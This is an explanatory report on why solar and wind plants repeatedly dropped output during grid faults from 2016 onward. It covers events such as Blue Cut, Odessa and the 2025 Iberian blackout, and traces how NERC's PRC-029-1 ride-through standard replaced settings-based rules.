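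It is hard to assign the blame to one side. The legal text was clear to a careful reader, but engineers copy the table into a settings file, and the most dangerous entry in this table was worded as a command. NERC later revised the standard. ReliabilityFirst's *More about PRC-024 Generator Frequency and Voltage Protective Relay Settings* (2020) explains that the new version explicitly says the area outside the no-trip zone is not a "Must-Trip Zone" and that an instantaneous trip must include filtering of the measurement.

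### Two meanings of "ride through"

The 450 MW in momentary cessation, by contrast, was lost at plants whose inverters measured the voltage correctly and responded as their makers intended. Most large solar inverters of the time stopped injecting current whenever the voltage was below 0.9 or above 1.1 per unit, and the voltage at those plants fell below 0.9.

Some manufacturers described momentary cessation as riding through a fault, because the inverter stayed connected. Grid engineers use "riding through" to mean that a generator keeps supplying current during the fault. NERC told the industry in a 2018 briefing that "in inverter language" momentary cessation was not a trip. PRC-024-2 forbade trips inside the no-trip zone but did not mention momentary cessation, so some owners and manufacturers concluded that it was allowed there.

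Some connection agreements in California required solar plants to remain online during a fault, but defined that as having no mechanical break between plant and grid, and added that such plants "may cease to inject current into the transmission grid during a fault". A plant could therefore comply fully, and count as online and riding through the fault, while supplying no current. The Texas operating guide, by contrast, did not allow momentary cessation during ride-through.

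The practice had come from local networks. NERC says in its guideline that the practice "unintentionally propagated" from small generators to large plants. Manufacturers told NERC that they had adopted it because local utilities wanted it for safety, not because the inverter needed it. The engineer Robert Zavadil recalls in ESIG's *So why is bulk solar PV different?* that when the wind industry worked out its rules for plants, nobody considered stopping the current. Wind engineers wanted as much reactive current as possible during a fault, to hold up the voltage.

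Momentary cessation does less harm than a trip if the inverter restores its output quickly. Inverters typically waited between 50 milliseconds and one second after the voltage recovered, and then ramped up. In the Blue Cut event, the ramp took about two minutes, nearly 3,000 times as long as the fault. Zavadil saw no reason for a solar inverter to delay its return to full current, since it has no spinning mass to control.

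This problem was also harder to fix than the frequency trips. One manufacturer said 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification, and perhaps replacement, to keep supplying current when voltage fell below 0.9 per unit. Some had power supplies and sensors that could not cope with low voltage. For others, a new team would have to take over old code, and the company might have to rebuild a test laboratory it had dismantled. Other inverters came from manufacturers that no longer existed.

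### Eleven losses in nine months

Once they knew what to look for, Southern California Edison and the state's grid operator searched their records and found eleven such losses from 16 August 2016 to 10 May 2017, including the four on the day of the fire. The other seven ranged from 38 to 579 MW, and three of them happened within an hour on 6 February 2017. In most cases the fault was an ordinary short circuit from one phase to ground, so a loss could occur without a wildfire or a fault between two phases. The list starts on the day of the fire, so it doesn't show how long the problem had existed.

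It may also be incomplete. The megawatt figures come from the utility's remote monitoring system, which recorded output about once every four seconds. If a plant stops for one second, the chance that a sample falls within that second is only about one in four. NERC warns that the monitoring could have understated the known losses and missed other events.

The frequency record allows a rough check on the main figure of 1,178 MW. From 2012 to 2015, the western grid's frequency settled on average 0.1 Hz lower for each 1,344 MW of lost generation, after first dipping about 1.5 times as far. On those averages, a loss of 1,178 MW would take the frequency from 60 Hz down to 59.866 Hz, and the measured low was 59.867 Hz. The agreement is partly luck, since individual events vary, but it suggests that the figure is about right for power that stayed off for several seconds. The check doesn't cover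 plants that stopped for a fraction of a second, because they would have barely moved the frequency.

Faults still cause losses of this size. In March 2024, a normally cleared fault caused the western grid to lose 1,046 MW of solar and wind power, according to WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*.

### Why the simulations had shown no loss

Grid operators simulate thousands of possible faults, and losing a single line to a short circuit is among the most routine. Guttromson and Behnke report that the western grid's planning models predicted no loss of output from any large solar plant in disturbances like this one. The models failed in a different way for each of the two main causes.

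The standard solar models did not provide for momentary cessation because a WECC task force developed them between 2009 and 2014, when few North American inverters used it. Engineers could still imitate the behaviour crudely with a lookup table that limits the current at up to four voltages. But they first had to know that the inverters in the field behaved that way, and enter those inverters' actual thresholds, delays and ramp rates.

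Such models could not reproduce the false frequency reading. A planning simulation covers a whole grid, so to save computing time it represents the voltage at each point as the size and angle of an ideal wave. It therefore contains no distorted waveform for a phase-locked loop to misread. Reproducing the error requires an electromagnetic transient (EMT) model, which calculates the waveform itself and the inverter's fast control loops. The EMT model would also need to include the manufacturer's real frequency calculation and its 10-millisecond timer.

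After the fire, the task force replaced the solar models in the affected region with one in which every plant stopped injecting current when voltage fell below 0.9 per unit. It then simulated the 11:45 fault again, and 4,013 MW went into momentary cessation, about nine times the roughly 450 MW observed. This was a deliberate worst case, on a system with high solar output, but it shows how much the result depends on a setting that planners had not known, since another assumption about that setting gives no loss.

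A more severe simulated fault, with all three phases shorted for four cycles at a major substation, dropped the voltage at 7,198 MW of solar plants below 0.9 per unit. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 reduced the affected capacity to 5,421 MW, and in a parallel study by Southern California Edison, few inverters were affected at a threshold of 0.5. If all 7,198 MW tripped, which the task force considered highly unlikely, the frequency fell to 59.37 Hz, low enough to disconnect customers. It fell only to about 59.84 Hz if the inverters restored their output within a second.

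On this basis, NERC advised that inverters using momentary cessation should return to full output within five seconds. Zavadil objected that on a grid like Hawaii's, five seconds "might as well be an eternity". NERC later treated the advice as a stopgap.

The task force left the frequency error out of its new simulations because the software could not represent it and the manufacturer was already changing the settings. That was reasonable for one known error in one company's product, but it did not give planners a way to find the next one. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues* (2023) found that about a quarter of the plants reporting to NERC had a phase-locked-loop protection that made them more likely to trip during ordinary grid faults, and that planning simulations still did not include this protection.

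## Why did similar failures keep happening after the first fix?

The fix for false frequency readings worked, but solar plants still lost output during the next fire. By 9 October 2017, the manufacturer whose inverters had misread the frequency during the Blue Cut fire had added a five-second delay to over 97% of its inverters at large Californian solar plants. That day the Canyon 2 fire caused two faults near Anaheim Hills, east of Los Angeles. No inverter tripped on frequency, but solar output fell by 682 MW after the first fault and 937 MW after the second, according to NERC and WECC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018).

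Both faults were short circuits between two phases, and breakers cleared each in under three cycles. Most solar inverters in the area still used momentary cessation, as they had in 2016. NERC briefing slides show that when the second fault occurred, 134 seconds after the first, solar output was only 74 MW below its level before the first fault. Inverters on a five-minute restart timer could not have returned within 134 seconds, so much of the first loss was probably momentary cessation followed by a slow recovery.

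The recovery was slow because the plant controller's software conflicted with the inverters' software. The controller normally limits how fast the plant changes its output, which helps the grid operator balance supply and demand. The inverters did not follow the controller's commands during the fault but followed them again once the voltage recovered, so the same limit applied as they restored their output.

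### A spike shorter than a tenth of a cycle

Most of the inverters that tripped did so because of high voltage. One recording from the event shows the voltage above 1.3 times its normal peak for 1.33 milliseconds, or 0.08 of a cycle. The table in the federal standard PRC-024-2 listed "Instantaneous Trip" at 1.2 per unit, and many inverters used that figure as their trip setting.

The standard was written with conventional plants' relays in mind, which filter the signal and work with an effective (root-mean-square) voltage. The inverters compared raw samples, taken thousands of times a second, with the same limit. If a spike lifts the top of the wave to 1.4 times normal for 0.08 of a cycle, a relay that filters the signal would read an effective voltage of only about 1.07 per unit over that cycle, which is within the normal range.

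The trip worked by opening a circuit breaker, which takes at least two or three cycles, so the spike was over long before the breaker opened. The trip therefore couldn't protect the inverter from the spike, as some manufacturers said it did; surge arresters do that. Every owner that replied to the investigators had based its settings on the standard's voltage curve, and some still read "may trip" as "must trip" four months after the Blue Cut report had tried to correct that reading.

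The spikes also pushed current backwards into some solar panels. One manufacturer's inverters classed this as a major fault that required a manual reset, and they stayed off for an average of 81 minutes. Manufacturers told the investigators that the reverse current did not damage the inverters, and that panels could carry at least their rated current in that direction.

Momentary cessation may have helped cause the spikes. Many of the plants had capacitors to hold up their internal voltage. When the inverters stopped supplying current and the grid voltage recovered abruptly, the capacitors may have made the voltage inside the plant overshoot. NERC and WECC called this interaction poorly understood and asked for detailed waveform simulations.

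### The losses that followed

The table lists the main US events from 2017 to 2023. The 2018 figures come from NERC and WECC's *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances* (2019), and the 2020 figures from their *San Fernando Disturbance* (2020). The 2021 Texas figures come from *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), by NERC and Texas RE, the regional body that oversees reliability in Texas. The 2022 Texas figures come from *Odessa Disturbance 2* (2022), by ERCOT, the state's grid operator. The Utah figures come from NERC and WECC's *2023 Southwest Utah Disturbance* (2023).

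| Event | Fault | Generation lost | Main causes at the solar plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canyon 2 fire, 9 October 2017 | Two faults, each between two phases | 682 MW, then 937 MW of solar | Voltage spikes, momentary cessation, slow recovery |
| Angeles Forest, 20 April 2018 | Between two phases, after a splice failed on a 500 kV line | 877 MW of solar, 200 MW of gas | Momentary cessation, high and low voltage, excess current, reverse current |
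| Palmdale Roost, 11 May 2018 | One phase to ground, after birds' nesting material built up on a 500 kV line | 711 MW of solar | As at Angeles Forest |
| San Fernando, 7 July 2020 | One phase to ground on two circuits, then all three phases | 205 MW, then 1,000 MW of solar | Momentary cessation, slow recovery, excess current |
| Odessa, Texas, 9 May 2021 | One phase to ground at a gas plant | 1,112 MW of solar, 36 MW of wind, 192 MW of gas | Loss of synchronism, high voltage, momentary cessation |
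| Odessa, Texas, 4 June 2022 | Failed lightning arrester on the 345 kV network | 1,709 MW of solar, 851 MW of thermal plant | Excess current, phase jumps, high voltage, imbalance on the direct-current side |
| Southwest Utah, 10 April 2023 | One phase to ground on a 345 kV line | 921 MW of solar | Loss of synchronism, high voltage, excess current, protection against islands |

The list is incomplete. Daily Energy Insider's *Report by NERC and WECC says reduction of solar resources could cause* covers an investigation of four more solar losses. NERC and WECC's *2022 California Battery Energy Storage System Disturbances* (2023) covers battery disturbances on 9 March and 6 April 2022. The western grid lost 1,046 MW in March 2024. By mid-2025, NERC had published ten major event reports and four Level 2 alerts on inverter plants, according to its *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance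 and Modeling* (2025).

Small generators on local networks also responded to some of these faults. Demand on California's grid appeared to jump by about 130 MW in the Angeles Forest event and 100 MW in the Palmdale Roost event, probably because rooftop solar had stopped supplying power.

### How Odessa's inverters tripped themselves

The fault on 9 May 2021 began when a surge arrester failed during a test start at a gas-fired plant. A breaker cleared it within three cycles. Solar plants up to 200 miles away reduced their output, and Texas lost about a quarter of the solar power it was producing.

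| Cause | Solar output lost |
|---|---|
| Loss of synchronism | 389 MW |
| High voltage, inverter protection | 269 MW |
| Momentary cessation with slow recovery | 153 MW |
| High voltage, relays on the plant's internal lines | 147 MW |
| Low frequency, inverters and relays | 69 MW |
| Unknown or not analysed | 85 MW |

Two large plants with inverters from the same manufacturer accounted for everything in the first row. Their inverters had a function that tripped them when the voltage phase shifted by about 10 degrees, regardless of the ride-through settings. *Large Angle Deviation in Grid-Following IBRs Upon Grid Voltage Dip*, by researchers at the University of South Florida and the developer RWE Clean Energy, is about how a distant fault can cause such a shift.

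A simplified circuit shows one way it can happen. Suppose an inverter sends a steady current I, in step with its own voltage, through a line of reactance X to a grid of voltage V, all in per unit. The inverter's voltage then leads the grid's by an angle δ, where

sin δ = X × I ÷ V

At full current, with X at 0.4, the angle is about 24 degrees when the grid voltage is normal. If the grid voltage falls to 0.72, the angle becomes 34 degrees, a shift of 10 degrees, even if the fault has not moved the phase of the grid itself. With a stronger connection, where X is 0.1, the same dip shifts the angle by only about 2 degrees. (The lowest voltage on the 345 kV network was 0.72 per unit, near the fault. A distant plant would usually see a shallower dip, so it would need a weaker connection or some additional shift from the grid to reach 10 degrees.)

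The manufacturer said other protection was enough to prevent damage to the inverter. It was shipping new inverters with the function switched off, but would remove it from existing ones only if the owner asked.

The high-voltage trips had a different mechanism, which investigators could see directly at the one plant that had recorded waveforms inside its inverters. During the dip, the inverters injected reactive current to hold the voltage up, as grid operators want. They kept injecting it briefly after the fault cleared and the voltage returned, which pushed the voltage at their own terminals above 1.3 per unit. The inverters then tripped on a limit that the manufacturer had hard-coded and plant staff could not change.

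At another plant, the inverters waited 100 milliseconds after the voltage recovered and then followed their last command, which was to inject reactive power. This raised the already high voltage further, and relays disconnected the plant's internal lines. Replacing momentary cessation with current injection therefore helps only if the controls also stop injecting at the right time.

Even the Blue Cut mechanism recurred on a small scale. One plant's inverters tripped on low frequency although the actual frequency never fell low enough to justify a trip, so they had probably mismeasured it. At a second plant, a relay measured frequency over three cycles and tripped with no delay, but its manufacturer recommended waiting at least five cycles.

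Texas had a smaller event on 26 June 2021. One plant that had tripped on loss of synchronism in May was partway through updating its inverters, and this time it tripped on excess current. NERC and Texas RE doubted that removing one kind of trip would be enough, since another might take its place. A year later, a second failed arrester near Odessa led to the loss of 1,709 MW at 14 solar plants, nine of which had also lost output in 2021.

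Thermal plants lost another 851 MW in the 2022 event, so the problem was not confined to inverters. The combined loss of 2,560 MW lowered the frequency to 59.7 Hz, and ERCOT called for 1,116 MW of reductions from customers who had agreed to use less power in emergencies.

### Utah had no new causes to find

NERC and WECC could leave most of the technical explanation out of their report on the failure of nine solar plants in southwest Utah in April 2023, because earlier reports had described every identified cause. The plants lost 921 MW, or 57% of the solar output in the eastern area of the utility PacifiCorp. About three quarters of the loss was at plants with inverters from one manufacturer, TMEIC. This does not show that TMEIC's inverters were worse than others, because the report gives no comparison with plants that stayed on.

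Another plant, which used a different manufacturer's equipment, lost 174 MW. Protection against unintentional islanding tripped some of its inverters. This protection is usually unnecessary on the high-voltage network, but it was on by default, and installers had left it on because the utilities' connection rules rarely mentioned it.

Two other plants had settings their owners did not expect. At one, all but two inverters had their voltage ride-through parameters disabled, and those two used momentary cessation. At the other, the owner's list of protection settings differed from the manufacturer's record from commissioning (the checks and adjustments made before a plant enters service), and neither company knew which was right.

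Manufacturers had already developed corrections for many of these faults, but several of the plants, which had entered service around 2016, still lacked them seven years later.

### What owners did with the alerts

On 20 June 2017, NERC issued its first alert on the subject, asking owners to prevent false frequency trips and to restore output within five seconds of momentary cessation. Owners had to reply by 31 August. They identified over 6,200 MW of solar capacity prone to the false trips, 37% of the capacity reported, and had corrected 68% of the affected capacity by the deadline. According to ESIG's *Recent Bulk Power System Disturbances Involving Solar PV*, almost 80% of the large-scale solar fleet used momentary cessation.

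NERC's second alert, on 1 May 2018, went further and asked owners to eliminate momentary cessation wherever the equipment allowed, because early simulations had found possible wide-area instability if inverters took longer than half a second to recover. NERC also asked owners to base voltage protection on what the hardware could withstand. The Angeles Forest event came 11 days before this alert and Palmdale Roost 10 days after, so neither shows much about whether the alert worked.

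Most owners replied that they could eliminate momentary cessation or improve the settings. In NERC's *Industry Webinar* (2020), engineers reported that many grid planners then received few simulation models or none, and that some of those models were unusable or represented the wrong equipment. They also reported that some owners refused to cooperate, and that planners often declared the updated models correct when even a cursory check by WECC found errors. *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability* concludes that nobody could tell which plants had changed their settings.

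The replies were still useful because they let engineers simulate a single line fault on the western grid with more realistic settings. The simulation assumed a mild summer day with high solar output. In the worst case, solar plants entered momentary cessation, voltages sagged, and a long-distance direct-current line stopped transmitting. The power it had been carrying then surged onto the alternating-current lines.

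| Settings in the simulation | Stable without emergency controls? | Lowest frequency without them | Lowest frequency with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default momentary cessation | No | Not applicable | 59.52 Hz |
| Settings then in use | Yes | 59.63 Hz | 59.60 Hz |
| Proposed improvements | Yes | 59.78 Hz | 59.71 Hz |

An earlier phase of the work had looked only at whether the western grid could withstand the loss of power, and found no risk to frequency stability. The effect of momentary cessation on voltage turned out to be the greater danger.

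San Fernando, more than two years after the second alert, was a fairer test of it. Momentary cessation accounted for 434 MW of the second loss at the plants the investigators studied. Some of those plants had old inverters that could not perform better, but others had newer ones that their owners could have adjusted. NERC and WECC concluded that outreach alone was not enough. When NERC sent a third alert on inverter performance in March 2023, so few owners replied that it extended the deadline by a month.

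### Which explanation fits?

Similar failures seem to have continued because NERC's advice was voluntary and many owners had to act on it separately. Texas owners knew about the guidelines and mostly did not follow them, and NERC found the same in the replies to its 2023 alert. To eliminate momentary cessation, owners often needed help from a manufacturer and sometimes had to replace hardware. The 2017 frequency fix was also voluntary, but it spread quickly. It needed one manufacturer to change one setting across its own fleet, at little cost. Voluntary advice seems to work when one company can carry out the whole repair, though one success is weak evidence for a general rule.

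The owners also had little reason to act. The binding standard required evidence that protection settings lay outside its no-trip zone, so auditors checked documents rather than whether the plant had stayed on during faults, and a plant could pass its audit and still trip. After the 2021 Odessa event, most owners had not noticed anything unusual until somebody asked. Several said their plants had "operated as designed", and the vast majority planned no changes.

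Many plants were too small to be covered. The 2018 alert reached only about half of the solar capacity on the western high-voltage network, because NERC's rules generally applied to plants of 75 megavolt-amperes (roughly 75 MW) or more. NERC did not know how plants in the other half were configured. But the size threshold can't explain the largest failures. The two Texas plants that lost synchronism dropped 239 MW and 150 MW, so both were well above it.

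Default settings and poor commissioning fit the evidence better. They account for the island protection and disabled ride-through in Utah and, in Texas, for the trip settings that consultants copied from the federal curve. Several Texas owners said they lacked the technical staff to question a consultant's recommendation. Some could not say what equipment their voltage relays were meant to protect.

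Inaccurate models explain why planners did not foresee the failures. NERC and Texas RE think detailed waveform simulations could have revealed the failures before the plants connected, but few planners ran them. MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* describes April 2025 findings that some models still did not match how plants behave. But inaccurate models do not explain why plants kept running with a known flaw for years after investigators had published its cause.

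The number of events is a poor measure of whether inverters were getting better or worse, partly because the number of solar plants that could fail was growing. Texas had 7,200 MW of large-scale solar in May 2021, 8,900 MW by the end of August, and signed agreements for about 25,000 MW more by 2023. Investigators were also looking harder. Southern California Edison found the Canyon 2 losses by searching for them, and at the time of San Fernando no rule required anyone to report such losses.

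### South Australia, 2016: a limit on repeated faults

Grid operators abroad had also discovered hidden behaviour during real disturbances. On 28 September 2016, a storm with tornadoes brought down transmission towers in South Australia, causing six voltage dips in about two minutes. The state's wind farms rode through the early dips, but nine of the farms then cut their output by a total of 456 MW in less than seven seconds.

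Most of these wind farms had a software limit on how many dips a turbine would ride through within a set period. According to the Australian Energy Market Operator's final report on the blackout, the operator had not known about the limit, and the simulation models it had received left out the limit. As wind power dropped, the flow on the main link from neighbouring Victoria rose so far that protection equipment disconnected the link. The frequency then fell too fast for the grid to be saved by automatically disconnecting some customers, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

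After the blackout, owners raised the limits by changing settings, so the turbines had always been able to ride through more dips. A test with a single fault, however severe, would not have revealed the problem, because the limit depended on what had happened in the previous minutes.

### Great Britain, 2019: an unstable controller

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and breakers cleared the fault normally. Hornsea One, a large offshore wind farm, reacted to the small voltage disturbance with growing oscillations in its reactive power. Protection systems then disconnected turbines, cutting the wind farm's output from 799 MW to 62 MW almost at once.

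The system operator and the regulator Ofgem traced the fall to the wind farm's voltage controls, which did not damp the oscillation enough. The controls had worked in ordinary conditions but became unstable on the weakened network. The fault had not damaged anything at Hornsea. The turbine manufacturer changed the software the next day.

A gas-fired plant at Little Barford also failed, losing 641 MW in three stages. In addition to the 150 MW of small generators that tripped on the phase shift, the system operator estimated that about 350 MW tripped because the frequency was changing quickly. In all, the grid lost nearly 1,900 MW, against about 1,000 MW of reserve. The frequency, normally 50 Hz, fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic equipment disconnected about 1.1 million customers. The settings on small generators had made a serious loss larger, much as Germany's 50.2 Hz rule had threatened to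 do.

### Iberia, 2025: who was controlling the voltage?

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 because voltage rose out of control. Oscillations had spread through the grid in the half hour before. Operators damped them with measures such as reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but these also raised the voltage. Plants in southern Spain then began to disconnect. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. An expert panel convened by the transmission operators' association ENTSO-E described the event as a cascade of overvoltages, a kind of blackout Europe had not seen before.

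Most of Spain's solar and wind plants were following rules that kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. Plants producing 1,000 MW at a power factor of 0.98, for instance, absorb about 200 megavars (the unit of reactive power). If they halve their output, they absorb about 100 megavars less, which pushes the voltage up. Their controls do nothing to correct the rise, even if the inverters are physically able to.

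Conventional plants were required to adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed, but the Spanish government's investigation found that several had absorbed less than they should have. The grid operator had scheduled ten conventional plants to help control the voltage, but one became unavailable the evening before, and the operator did not replace it. Some plants disconnected before the grid voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed it. The plants, the operator and the rules all contributed to the blackout, so it would be wrong to blame solar power or low inertia alone.

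In June 2025, Spain's regulator approved a revised procedure that lets renewable plants control voltage actively. Work on that change had begun years before the blackout. In October, after the operator warned of new rapid voltage swings, the regulator temporarily changed several operating procedures.

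## How did ride-through become a binding requirement?

Wind farms had a binding ride-through rule eleven years before the Blue Cut fire. FERC's Order No. 661, issued in June 2005, required new wind farms larger than 20 MW to stay online through a voltage dip only if the grid operator's study showed that reliability depended on it. Six months later, Order No. 661-A dropped that condition. After a transition period, every new large wind farm had to stay online through a three-phase fault that pulled the voltage on the grid side of its transformer to zero for up to nine cycles, or 0.15 seconds.

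FERC put the rule in its standard connection agreement, so it bound new wind farms but not existing ones. The orders did not cover solar plants, which were rare at that size in 2005, and they set no time limit for restoring full output after a fault.

### From settings to behaviour

PRC-024, the federal standard that manufacturers misread before the Blue Cut fire, regulated only protection settings. FERC approved a revised version, PRC-024-3, in 2020 after what RTO Insider's *FERC Accepts New Inverter Standard* calls a two-year effort. The revision still regulated only settings.

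PRC-029-1, which replaces it for inverter plants, requires the owner to design the plant to ride through disturbances and requires the plant to do so in operation. NERC's *Reply Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) call the old approach "protection-based" and the new one "performance-based". A performance rule does not have to list every function that might stop an inverter, because the owner is responsible whichever one operates. This was an advantage because investigators had kept finding new ones, from reverse current to lost synchronism.

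Synchronous generators and two older types of wind turbine remain under a settings rule, now called PRC-024-4. Wind and solar trade associations called the difference in treatment discriminatory. NERC answered that engineers understand how rotating machines respond to faults, and that their controls rarely cause unnecessary trips. FERC agreed that the technologies differ too much to need identical rules. NERC's argument is convincing for the machine itself but weaker for the rest of the power station, since thermal plants also lost output in the 2022 Odessa event.

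### Why didn't FERC simply adopt the IEEE standard?

Engineers had already agreed on suitable limits in IEEE 2800-2022, a voluntary standard that defines the combinations of voltage, frequency and duration that a large inverter plant must ride through. Several organisations urged FERC to align the federal rule with it.

NERC objected that IEEE had not written its clauses for enforcement, that the text is not free to read, and that it does not address FERC's specific directives. FERC left the choice to NERC, which used IEEE's terms and most of its numbers in PRC-029-1. In ESIG's *Forum for the Implementation of Reliability Standards for Transmission (i2X FIRST)* (2026), however, engineers from the research institute EPRI say that PRC-029-1 omits important technical details on performance.

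NERC also left out some of IEEE's exceptions, such as one for severe and sustained imbalance between the three phases. Its limits are much the same as IEEE's, but fewer exceptions allow an owner to miss them. This probably explains why NERC could tell FERC both that it had rejected limits stricter than IEEE's and that its standard was stricter than IEEE's.

### Order No. 901 sets the deadlines

FERC forced the issue on 19 October 2023 with Order No. 901, which noted that the industry had known about the problem "since at least 2016". The order told NERC to write binding standards in four areas: data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and performance. It also staged the deadlines:

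- By 4 November 2024, NERC had to file the ride-through rules, along with rules for recording and investigating disturbances (PRC-028 and PRC-030).
- By 4 November 2025, it had to file the modelling standards, which FERC approved in February 2026, according to Henry (2026), in *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901*.
- By 4 November 2026, it had to file the standards for planning and operational studies.

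FERC also dictated much of the content. The rules had to require plants to keep injecting current during a disturbance, prohibit momentary cessation inside the no-trip zone, and cover the speed of recovery and loss of synchronism. NERC could exempt existing plants from the voltage requirements only where compliance would mean physically changing the equipment.

### Three failed ballots and a conference

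NERC's standards normally need approval in an industry ballot, where plant owners vote alongside utilities and others. The ride-through standard failed three ballots between April and August 2024.

On 15 August, NERC's board invoked Section 321 of its rules, a special procedure it can use when voters reject a standard that FERC has ordered. NERC then had 45 days to hold a conference, revise the draft and ballot it again. The draft would count as approved with two-thirds support, and the board could still consider adopting it with 60%.

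The conference, on 4 and 5 September, dealt largely with frequency. The third draft required plants to tolerate a wider frequency range than IEEE 2800 did. One panellist estimated that about 20 GW of installed capacity could not meet this requirement, and manufacturers said that many inverters designed before 2014 would need new hardware. NERC's *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered, Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-029-1* (2024) reports that in the straw polls, 64% of those voting wanted to keep the old PRC-024 limits for existing plants and 29% preferred IEEE's. For future plants, 90% chose IEEE's.

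NERC adopted the IEEE frequency limits for all plants. Most existing inverters could already meet them, so returning to the PRC-024 limits would have required less than those inverters could do. For inverters that could not meet the IEEE limits, NERC extended the hardware exemption to cover frequency, although Order No. 901 had not mentioned a frequency exemption. NERC's survey data suggested that about twice as many plants would have failed the third draft's requirements as would fail the new draft's.

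The recent disturbances NERC presented all involved voltage, which suggests that this concession does little harm. But large frequency disturbances are rare, so a few years of event reports provide little evidence about them.

NERC conceded less on the definition of "ride-through". In the poll, 68% favoured a definition close to IEEE's, under which a plant continues operating "as specified". That wording could allow momentary cessation. NERC found it unclear and instead adapted an alternative that only 16% had favoured.

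The revised standard passed with 77.88% approval. The board adopted it on 8 October 2024, and NERC filed it on 4 November, the deadline. FERC approved it in Order No. 909 on 24 July 2025.

### What PRC-029-1 requires

The first requirement defines a "must ride-through zone". The table gives the voltage limits from NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources* (2024). They apply to the voltage on the grid side of the plant's main transformer.

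| Voltage (per unit) | What the plant must do | Minimum time: solar, batteries and plants on direct-current links | Minimum time: other wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | May trip | None | None |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | Keep exchanging current | 1 s | 1 s |
| Above 1.05, up to 1.10 | Operate normally | 1,800 s | 1,800 s |
| 0.90 to 1.05 | Operate normally | No limit | No limit |
| Below 0.90 | Keep exchanging current | 6 s | 3 s |
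| Below 0.70 | Keep exchanging current | 3 s | 2.5 s |
| Below 0.50 | Keep exchanging current | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Below 0.25 | Keep exchanging current | 0.32 s | 0.16 s |
| Below 0.10 | May stop current if necessary to avoid tripping | 0.32 s | 0.16 s |

A plant may still disconnect inside the zone in four cases: it must disconnect to clear a fault, an accepted hardware limit prevents it from staying connected, voltage is too high relative to frequency for a set time, or switching on the grid makes the phase jump by more than 25 degrees. The last exception does not apply if a fault caused the jump.

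The second requirement covers what the plant does while it stays connected. During a voltage dip, it must supply as much current as it can to support the voltage, prioritizing reactive current unless the grid operator specifies otherwise. If the voltage falls below 0.10 per unit, the plant may briefly stop supplying current, which is called momentary cessation, but it must start again within five cycles once the voltage rises above that level. When the voltage returns to the normal range, the plant must restore its power within one second, unless the grid operator sets a different time.

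The third requirement covers frequency. A plant must run indefinitely between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz and for 299 seconds outside that range, and it may trip only below 57 Hz or above 61.8 Hz. It must also ride through frequency changes of up to 5 Hz per second, averaged over at least a tenth of a second. Readings taken while a fault starts or clears do not count towards that rate.

Many of the clauses match a failure that investigators had already found.

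| Earlier failure | Clause that now covers it |
|---|---|
| False frequency readings (Blue Cut) | Plants calculate frequency over a period, typically three to six cycles, and may not base settings on a single reading |
| Trips on very short voltage spikes (Canyon 2) | Instantaneous voltage trips must filter the measurement over at least one cycle |
| Momentary cessation at 0.9 per unit (several events) | Plants may stop their current only below 0.10 per unit |
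| Recovery over minutes (several events) | Full available power within one second |
| Loss of synchronism (Odessa, 2021) | A phase-locked loop that loses the grid's angle does not excuse a trip |
| Inverters raising their own voltage (Odessa, 2021) | A plant may not itself push the voltage over the limits as the grid recovers |
| A hidden cap on repeated dips (South Australia, 2016) | Plants must ride through up to four voltage deviations in any ten seconds |

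The penalties also reflect the change of principle. An owner commits a violation of the highest of four severity levels if the plant fails to ride through a real disturbance, and of the lowest if its design falls short.

### Ten seconds at an imaginary solar plant

Suppose a 100 MW solar plant is at full output when a fault occurs nearby. Breakers clear it, but stalled air conditioners hold the voltage down for a while. The line then recloses onto the same fault, and a third fault follows, closer to the plant.

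| Time | Voltage (per unit) | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 s | 0.40 | Keep supplying current |
| 0.1 to 1.7 s | 0.80 | Keep supplying current |
| 1.7 to 4.0 s | 0.97 | Return to 100 MW by 2.7 s |
| 4.0 to 4.1 s | 0.40 | Keep supplying current |
| 4.1 to 5.7 s | 0.80 | Keep supplying current |
| 5.7 to 8.0 s | 0.97 | Return to 100 MW by 6.7 s |
| 8.0 to 8.1 s | 0.05 | May stop current if necessary to avoid tripping |
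| After 8.1 s | 0.97 | Restart current by about 8.18 s and return to 100 MW by 9.1 s |

The standard adds up the time at each level over any ten seconds. The voltage was below 0.90 for 3.5 seconds, against a limit of six, and below 0.50 for 0.3 seconds, against a limit of 1.2. It did not return to normal between 0.40 and 0.80, so there were three deviations. The solar plant is therefore not allowed to trip. A wind farm with the same voltage could trip late in the second recovery, when its total passed three seconds.

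Now suppose the solar plant stays connected and restarts its current at 8.15 seconds, but doesn't reach 100 MW until 9.6 seconds. It has missed the standard's deadline by half a second, a violation that an auditor who checked only its trip settings would not have found.

The counting rule can also require too much of a plant. Each ten-second period has its own allowance, so a plant must in principle survive bad periods back to back indefinitely. This is useful against a software counter like South Australia's, because six dips in two minutes would not justify a trip unless five fell within ten seconds, but it is a serious difficulty for equipment that heats up.

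The New York State Reliability Council also found that the frequency clause has no exception for very low voltage, so a literal reading could require a plant to ride through zero volts indefinitely. FERC declined to send the standard back and encouraged NERC to deal with such problems through sensible enforcement and later corrections.

### Which plants deserve an exemption?

The fourth requirement lets the owner of a plant that was in service when the standard took effect claim a hardware exemption. The exemption covers only the part of the requirements that the plant's equipment cannot meet, and it ends when the owner replaces the limiting hardware.

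The owner has to identify that hardware, state what the plant can still do, and show that neither new software nor new settings would solve the problem. The regional compliance body then accepts or rejects the claim. According to a footnote in the standard, acceptance verifies only that the owner has supplied all the required information, not that the hardware limit is real. Grid operators receive a copy without anything the manufacturer considers proprietary, and they can ask questions.

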